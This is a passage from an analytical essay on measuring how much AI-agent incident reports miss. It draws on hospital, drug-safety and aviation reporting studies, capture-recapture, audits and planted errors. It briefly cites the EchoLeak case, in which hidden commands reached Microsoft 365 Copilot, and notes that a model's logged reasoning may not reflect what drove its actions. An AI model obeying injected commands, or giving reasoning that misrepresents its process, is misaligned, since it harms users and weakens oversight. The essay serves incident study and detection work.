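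A duty to report may weaken detection, because an operator who compares an agent's files with the originals will have failures to report to a regulator, while one who never checks will have none. One remedy is to require operators to look for failures. Mengesha and colleagues note that Article 72 of the AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and that the code of practice for general-purpose models contains a similar commitment. Neither specifies how to analyze the data, so a provider could collect complaints and crash reports under such a rule without ever checking whether the agent's finished work was correct.

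### What an incident report should contain

Even when an operator reports a failure, the public account often leaves out why it happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* explains that public information about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is not enough to determine whether Copilot failed to recognize the hidden commands as malicious or recognized them and obeyed anyway. These two failures need different fixes.

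The paper proposes fields that would help investigators tell such causes apart. It divides causes into three kinds: how developers built and trained the system, the circumstances of its use (such as unclear instructions or excessive permissions), and the agent's own errors in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. Because some of the evidence is private, the paper distinguishes what belongs in a report from what a company should keep in case investigators ask for it.

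| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete inputs and outputs, including the model's written reasoning, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, links to public documents, non-sensitive settings | Design and training documents, a history of changes, and access for rerunning serious incidents |
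| Tools | What each tool is, what it can do and reach, and whether it needs a login or key | What the agent did with it, what it returned, any errors, and its state before, during and after use |

The logged reasoning would be better evidence than the confessions in press reports, because the model wrote it before acting and not in response to an accusation. According to the paper, such reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so it is still weaker evidence than the commands.

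The most useful item for silent harm is probably the tool's state before and after use. For the sales spreadsheet, that would mean keeping a copy of the file from before the agent edited it. The copy would help only if somebody compared it with the edited file. A company that follows the proposal and stores both versions until an investigator asks for them may never discover that an incident occurred.

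Wu argues for two more fields, the silent period (how long a failure went unnoticed) and the discovery channel (how it was found). Log times can show when a failure began, but someone has to record when it was discovered. With both fields, a designer could see, for example, that failures caught by customers had lasted for weeks while those caught by a nightly file comparison had lasted for hours.

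The Medicare case shows that both fields need careful definitions. The access was silent for up to 54 days if the count stops when OpenAI found it, but for 84 if it stops when Services Australia read the email. A report should therefore give separate dates for when the developer and the affected party learned of the access. "Log review" would be a correct entry for the discovery channel, but it would omit that the review was not routine and was prompted by the attack on Hugging Face. A safety team that read only that entry might conclude that routine log reviews catch such failures.

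## Estimating what incident reports leave out

To find out how many failures its incident reports miss, an operator has to look for harm in cases nobody complained about. Hospitals have done this for decades. Reviewers read patients' records for signs of injury, then check whether staff reported the injuries.

### Hospital reports checked against patients' records

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, used a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly serves older Americans. A first check of records, diagnosis codes and readmissions found 420 cases of possible harm from medical care. Physicians then read those patients' records and identified 302 harmful events, ranging from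 injuries that healed after treatment to deaths. The office asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems had captured each event, and they answered for 293.

Every hospital that replied had a reporting system, and these systems had captured 40 of the events, or about 14 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10 to 18). According to administrators, staff had probably not seen 62 per cent of the events as something to report, often because there was no obvious mistake or the harm was an expected side effect. Another 25 per cent were kinds of harm that staff usually report but had not. Most of the events were therefore missed at the second of the six filters, recognition, even though somebody had written the evidence into the patient's record. The 14 per cent may be a little low, because the hospitals were looking for reports about two years old and may not have found or disclosed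 them all.

Classen, Resar and colleagues found an even larger gap at three large American hospitals with well-developed safety programs (*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, 2011). They reviewed the records of 795 randomly selected adult patients. Nurses and pharmacists looked for "triggers", such as an abnormal lab result or an antidote to a drug, and investigated whether each one was a sign of an injury. A physician had to approve the result. This method found 354 harmful events, compared with 35 found by an automated search of discharge codes and four in the hospitals' voluntary reports.

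The two studies may disagree partly because they counted different things as reports. The HHS office counted entries in specialized records, such as infection and skin care logs, as well as ordinary incident forms. The patients it studied also came from hospitals across the country, and most were probably older.

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed the trigger method and partly funded the study by Classen and colleagues, all of whom had some tie to the institute. They had the method checked at one hospital, where a separate team searched all the medical, financial and administrative information on the same patients. The trigger method had flagged 95 per cent of the patients this team found to have been harmed, and the hospital's voluntary reports had flagged none. But the team still depended on what staff had written down, and if a nurse gave the wrong dose and recorded the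 right one, a review of the records would probably miss the error.

Drug safety has the longest list of such comparisons. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and compared the results with reports to official schemes. In the median study, 94 per cent of the side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, still call underreporting a major limitation of voluntary schemes.

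It is tempting to borrow one of these figures to correct a count of AI incidents. If a share u of events goes unreported, the true total is the number of reports multiplied by

1 / (1 − u)

If 94 per cent of harms from drugs go unreported, the true total is about 17 times the number reported. This multiplier falls to 5.6 if 82 per cent go unreported and rises to 50 if 98 per cent do. It therefore varies ninefold within the middle half of studies of a single kind of harm, in a field where professionals know they are supposed to report. It would not be sensible to apply a multiplier from drug studies to AI agents.

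### How the missed harms differed from the reported ones

The HHS Office of Inspector General also published its results by type of harm, so readers can check whether the hospitals' reports left out all types at similar rates or some more than others.

| Type of harm | Events found in records | Events reported | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall with injury | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Pressure ulcer, stage I, II or unstaged | 19 | 5 | 26% |
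| Delirium or other mental change linked to medication | 29 | 7 | 24% |
| Excessive bleeding linked to medication | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| Low blood sugar linked to medication | 17 | 2 | 12% |
| Too much intravenous fluid | 24 | 0 | 0% |
| All types, including those not listed | 293 | 40 | 14% |

Falls made up 2 per cent of the harmful events but 12.5 per cent of the reports. They were about seven times as likely to be reported as the average harmful event, which raised their share of the reports by about the same factor, as the formula for recorded shares predicts. Fluid overload made up 8 per cent of the events and none of the reports.

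Falls are the more convincing example, even though there were only five. If each fall had the average 14 per cent chance of being reported, the chance that staff would report all five would be about 1 in 20,000. At the same rate, the chance that all 24 fluid overload events would go unreported is about 3 per cent, which is not very surprising for one type among dozens.

A fall is easier to identify than harm that develops gradually, as it may when a patient receives too much fluid. Hospital administrators told the HHS office they worried that underreporting could draw money toward "more easily identifiable occurrences that happen at a point in time", such as falls, and away from slower problems such as blood clots. Similarly, a deleted database is probably easier to identify than an altered spreadsheet, whose effects may appear gradually.

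The office sorted the 293 events into 48 types, and 27 of those types, covering 117 events, had no reports. A list of hospital harms built from the 40 reports would therefore have missed more than half the types. The low overall reporting rate could explain most of these gaps without any bias against particular types. Many types had only a few events, so if every event had the same 14 per cent chance of being reported, about 24 types would be missing on average. A list of agent failures could likewise have large gaps because few failures of any kind become public.

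Even the most serious events usually went unreported. In the HHS sample, hospital staff had reported only two of the 18 events that led to permanent disability or death. Classen and colleagues found eight events in their most severe category, death, and none of them appeared in the voluntary reports. Hazell and Shakir's results on the effect of severity are more mixed. In five studies of general practice, 95 per cent of all reactions went unreported but only 80 per cent of the more serious ones, so a serious reaction was about four times as likely to be reported as reactions overall. In five hospital studies, 95 per cent of serious reactions went unreported.

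These results weaken the argument that reporting naturally favors the harms that matter most, but they don't refute it for AI incidents. Journalists choose stories partly for their drama, whereas a hospital's incident form can be used to report any injury. Severity may therefore influence what enters an AI incident database more than it influences what hospitals record, but nobody has measured the difference.

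The medical evidence also supports the earlier argument that a duty to report can reveal only what an organization already knows. *Few adverse events reported to state systems* summarizes a companion study by the HHS office. An estimated 12 per cent of harmful events met state reporting requirements, but hospitals reported only 1 per cent. The study concluded that most of the missing reports were missing because the hospitals' own systems had not identified the events, rather than because hospitals neglected to report events they knew about.

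### Why NASA's aviation reports cannot measure frequency

Reporting an incident is safer in aviation than in most industries, but the reports still don't give a reliable count of incidents. NASA runs the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives limited immunity from penalties to people who report an incident within 10 days. Pilots who broke a rule therefore have more to gain from reporting than pilots who only saw something dangerous. Who reports also depends on who knows about the system and how severe they think the incident was.

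On its page about the system, the FAA warns that the reports "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends", but adds that they may be very effective for identifying hazards. NASA's Office of Inspector General likewise describes the system as "not suitable for comparative statistical analysis" of changes in aviation safety. In a similar system for AI, protection from penalties would also affect which failures became public, because companies would have most reason to report the ones they expected to be punished for.

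NASA designed a survey, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service, to capture what incident reports leave out. It asked pilots about safety-related events instead of waiting for them to file reports. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, reviewed the project in 2009. It agreed that sample surveys can provide valid rates and trends but found that this one had not. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that the Council warned against using the results to measure either.

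Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reports that the survey's eligibility rules excluded many active airline pilots. A flight engineer's certificate helped make a pilot eligible, and pilots who held one tended to be senior and to fly widebody aircraft. The survey therefore over-represented large aircraft. The questionnaire also combined events from very different parts of the industry.

An AI company could easily repeat NASA's mistake by checking a random sample of its agents' work drawn only from customers who let it store their files. Hospitals and banks might be more likely to refuse storage, and the sample would then under-represent them however carefully the company drew it.

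### Estimating a total from two overlapping lists

Outsiders usually cannot inspect an operator's records, but they may have two separate lists of incidents. Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between the lists. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake. They might mark and release 100 fish, then later catch 80 and find marks on 20. A quarter of the second catch is marked, so the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of all the fish, and the lake contains around 400.

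If two lists contain n₁ and n₂ incidents, with m on both, the estimated total is

N̂ = n₁n₂ / m

Wang and colleagues published enough figures to try this on AI agents, although they used them only to show that one database would not give adequate coverage. They compared 20 AIAAIC records and 16 AIID records that had "agent" in the title, and found that six incidents appeared in both. The lists therefore contained 20 + 16 − 6 = 30 distinct incidents. The estimated total is

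N̂ = (20 × 16) / 6 ≈ 53

The simple formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small. Chapman's correction adds 1 to each number and subtracts 1 at the end:

N̂ = (21 × 17) / 7 − 1 = 50

About 20 incidents would then be missing from both lists, but this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only six matches. An approximate 95 per cent interval for the total runs from 28 to 72, although the total cannot be below the 30 incidents already found.

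Shared news sources probably make this estimate too low. The formula assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. But both databases rely heavily on the press, so they tend to include the same widely covered incidents and miss the same obscure ones.

Suppose there are really 200 incidents, 20 famous and 180 obscure. Each database has a 60 per cent chance of including a given famous incident and a 5 per cent chance of including a given obscure one. On average, each would contain 21 incidents, with 7.65 in both. The lists would look much like the real ones, but the formula would give a total of about 58, less than a third of the true number.

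Differences in titles could instead make the estimate too high. If AIAAIC's title describes an incident as an "agent" failure and AIID's title gives only the product's name, a title search finds the incident in AIAAIC but not in AIID. Suppose this happened to two of AIAAIC's 20 incidents. Adding them to AIID's list would bring that list to 18 incidents and the overlap to eight, so the estimate would fall to (20 × 18) / 8 = 45. Nobody knows which of the two errors is larger.

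The figure of 53 is also far below the number of agent incidents in general, because most of the relevant titles do not include the word "agent". Wang and colleagues searched the same databases more broadly and collected 695 incidents. Before screening, they had 979 records, and they found only 29 incidents that appeared in both databases. The formula gives a total of roughly 7,100 to 7,500 from these numbers, depending on which database's copies were removed as duplicates. However, many of the records did not involve agent failures, and the researchers may have missed some duplicates because the two databases described them differently. The result is therefore not a better estimate, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the search and on how duplicates are matched.

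Another problem arises when lists tend to find different kinds of events. The three methods used by Classen and colleagues found 354, 35 and 4 events, which add up to the reported total of 393. Either no two methods found the same event, or the researchers credited each event to only one method. If there was no overlap, the simple formula would divide by zero. An operator could have the same problem comparing customers' complaints with a nightly file check, because customers notice deletions and the check might find mostly altered figures.

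Even with perfect matching, capture-recapture can't account for events that have no chance of entering either list. If agents altered another 9,000 spreadsheets and nobody noticed, neither list would change, so the estimate wouldn't change either. At best, the method estimates how many incidents the databases could have recorded but didn't.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues instead use incident records only as a minimum and estimate the scale of harm from other data. They start with conversations in which American users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask in how many the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. The total number of these conversations measures exposure, and the number with a bad response measures harm.

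Since no company publishes either number, they built the estimates in three steps.

1. They estimated how many Americans used chatbots each week, starting from ChatGPT's published user numbers. They assumed that 18 per cent of its users were American and adjusted for its share of visits to chatbot websites. The result rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

2. They multiplied the number of users by 0.15 per cent. OpenAI had reported that about this share of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

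3. They multiplied again by the share of bad responses. From OpenAI's published tests, they estimated this share at 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent for the rest of the year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matches in AIID | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Estimated relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

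Harm grew more slowly than exposure, so the rate of harm fell to about 1.7 / 3 ≈ 0.57 of its earlier value. Mengesha and colleagues invert this division, writing "3/1.7 = 0.55", but they correctly conclude that the rate fell. A reader with only the AIID count would have seen a sixfold rise and might have concluded that each conversation had become more dangerous.

Dividing the 12 records by the 4 million conversations would not give the chance that a harmful conversation enters the database, because the two figures count different things. Six of the records describe individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three describe safety tests, and three are broader accounts, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. The 4 million figure is also only roughly a count of conversations, because OpenAI's 0.15 per cent is a share of weekly users. Someone who has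 five such conversations in a week counts once, and a single conversation that lasts three weeks may count three times.

The estimated fall in the rate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so errors in the number of users largely cancel out when they divide harm by exposure. That leaves the share of bad responses, which was 60 per cent in 2024 and averaged about 33 per cent in 2025. OpenAI had an interest in showing improvement, and it measured its models on "challenging" conversations, which may produce more bad responses than typical ones do.

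Other companies' chatbots may not have improved as quickly. If they accounted for 35 per cent of the relevant conversations in 2025 and still responded badly in 60 per cent of them, the overall share of bad responses would still have fallen, to about 43 per cent, or 0.71 of its earlier value. But there would have been about 5.1 million harmful conversations instead of 4 million.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge much of this uncertainty. They allowed the harm estimates to be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5, then drew random values within those ranges. Of these draws, 59 per cent supported more exposure with a falling rate of harm, 10 per cent supported a worsening problem, and the remaining 32 per cent were inconclusive. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the calculation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent even though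 one estimate was based on the other.

Mengesha and colleagues also decline to classify a harm when the data are too weak. They labelled cyberattacks and deepfake scams "unclassifiable", partly because failed attacks go unreported and attackers do not disclose how often they try. They could classify fraud that uses cloned voices, but only with a weak measure of exposure. A similar estimate for altered spreadsheets would need the number of files that agents edit and the share they damage. Operators can count the edited files, but someone would have to inspect the files to find the share that are damaged.

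### Random audits of agents' logs

An operator could copy the design of the HHS study by reviewing a random sample of completed tasks for harm, whether or not anyone had complained. For each harm they found, the reviewers would check whether a customer, employee or automated alarm had already reported it.

Suppose a company's agents complete 20,000 tasks a month and reviewers check 400 of them, which takes 100 hours at 15 minutes each. They find six silent errors, a rate of 1.5 per cent, which suggests about 300 errors in the month, with a 95 per cent interval of about 140 to 650. That interval is wide, but it is much more informative than a count of two complaints.

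Auditing for rare errors takes a lot of time. If one task in 10,000 contains a certain kind of error, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example. At 15 minutes per task, that would take 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person.

Triggers could reduce the amount of review needed, as they do in hospitals. Software could flag a task if the agent changed cells outside the requested range, shared a file with someone outside the company, or made two payments just below an approval limit. Reviewers would read every flagged task and a small random sample of the others, because the triggers would catch only the kinds of errors their designers expected. If reviewers checked one in 100 unflagged tasks, each error they found would represent about 100 errors among all unflagged tasks.

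Reviewers also need evidence such as the original of each file that an agent edited, and they may not recognize a leak unless they know who was allowed to see a file. They have to finish before the company deletes its logs, and customers might reasonably object to reviewers reading private data.

Some harm never appears in a log. The log may show that a support agent gave a customer incorrect advice, but probably not that she acted on it a month later and lost money. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot might be visible only across hundreds of conversations, and a random sample might include only two of them. An audit's results would also apply only to the company that did it, and a company willing to look for its own errors may not be typical.

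### Planting errors to measure detection

Reviewers in an audit may miss some errors, and an operator could estimate how many by deliberately planting errors for them to find. Researchers have already tested software this way. Jiang and colleagues planted 180 errors in documents to test their checking program, and Wu deliberately broke a personal-assistant system to see whether its alarms worked.

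Suppose a manager changes 50 figures in copies of the company's reports, keeps a list of the changes, and sends the copies through the normal checks. If P is the number of planted errors, k the number of planted errors that staff find, and R the number of real errors that they find, the estimated number of real errors is

R × P / k

If staff find five of the 50 planted errors, their detection rate is about 10 per cent. If they also find 12 real errors in the same reports, the formula gives an estimate of 12 × 50 / 5 = 120 real errors in total. Because they found only five planted errors, the detection rate could plausibly be from about 4 to 21 per cent, so the total could be between roughly 60 and 280.

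The calculation is a form of capture-recapture in which the planted errors serve as the marked fish. It is accurate only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. A manager who plants an error by changing $48 to $8,400 will probably overestimate how well staff detect agents' errors, which may look more plausible. If staff were half as likely to notice real errors as planted ones, the estimate would have to rise from 120 to 240. Planting errors similar in size and location to those an audit has already found would make the test more realistic.

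To detect leaks, a company could add an invented customer to its records, with an email address used nowhere else. Any message to that address from an outsider would suggest that someone had obtained the record. This test is cheap and can run for years, but it misses anyone who reads the record without writing to the address. To test for missed rule-breaking, the company could enter a split refund to an invented customer in its accounts and see whether an auditor questions it.

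The main danger is that a planted error causes real damage, for example if somebody orders stock from the altered report before the manager restores it. Working with copies reduces the risk, but staff who know that a document is a copy may check it less carefully, or more carefully if they suspect a test. The company also has to keep a reliable list of the planted errors and remove them all afterwards, which takes staff time and may lose it some of their trust.

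Planted errors measure only detection, not whether staff would blame the agent, disclose the failure or keep a record of it. They also cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

### Using ranges for inclusion probabilities

Researchers who have only public records can still test how much their conclusions depend on unequal reporting. For each type of harm, they can choose a low and a high value for the probability that an incident enters the records, then check which conclusions hold throughout the range.

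Suppose a database contains five deletions, nine unwanted purchases and one silent corruption, roughly what we would expect in the invented year used earlier. The implied number of events is the number of records divided by the inclusion probability. The table shows a range for each category. For deletions and purchases, the range comes from halving and doubling the original guesses. For corruptions, it comes from halving and doubling each of the five uncertain factors, which makes it much wider.

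| | Records | Inclusion probability | Implied events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 5 | 2.5% to 10% | 50 to 200 |
| Unwanted purchases | 9 | 0.5% to 2% | 450 to 1,800 |
| Silent corruptions | 1 | 0.0003% to 0.32% | About 310 to 320,000 |

Within these ranges, estimated corruptions always outnumber estimated deletions, even though the database contains five times as many deletions as corruptions. Whether corruptions also outnumber purchases depends on which guesses are used. The table doesn't account for chance, which affects the corruption estimate most because it is based on a single record that could be a fluke.

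Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The range for corruptions spans a factor of about 1,000, so by that standard a researcher should not publish an estimate for them. An audit that measured even one or two of the five factors could narrow the range considerably.

A researcher can calculate a range in an afternoon without access to private files. But the limits are still guesses, and choosing narrow ones can make almost any ranking look secure. The method also cannot find missing categories, because zero records divided by any inclusion probability is still zero. The researcher would have to learn from a test or an audit that a category exists, and could then use the absence of records only to set an upper limit on the number of events. If each event independently had a 0.01 per cent chance of being recorded, a database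 with no records of that kind would still be compatible with about 30,000 events.
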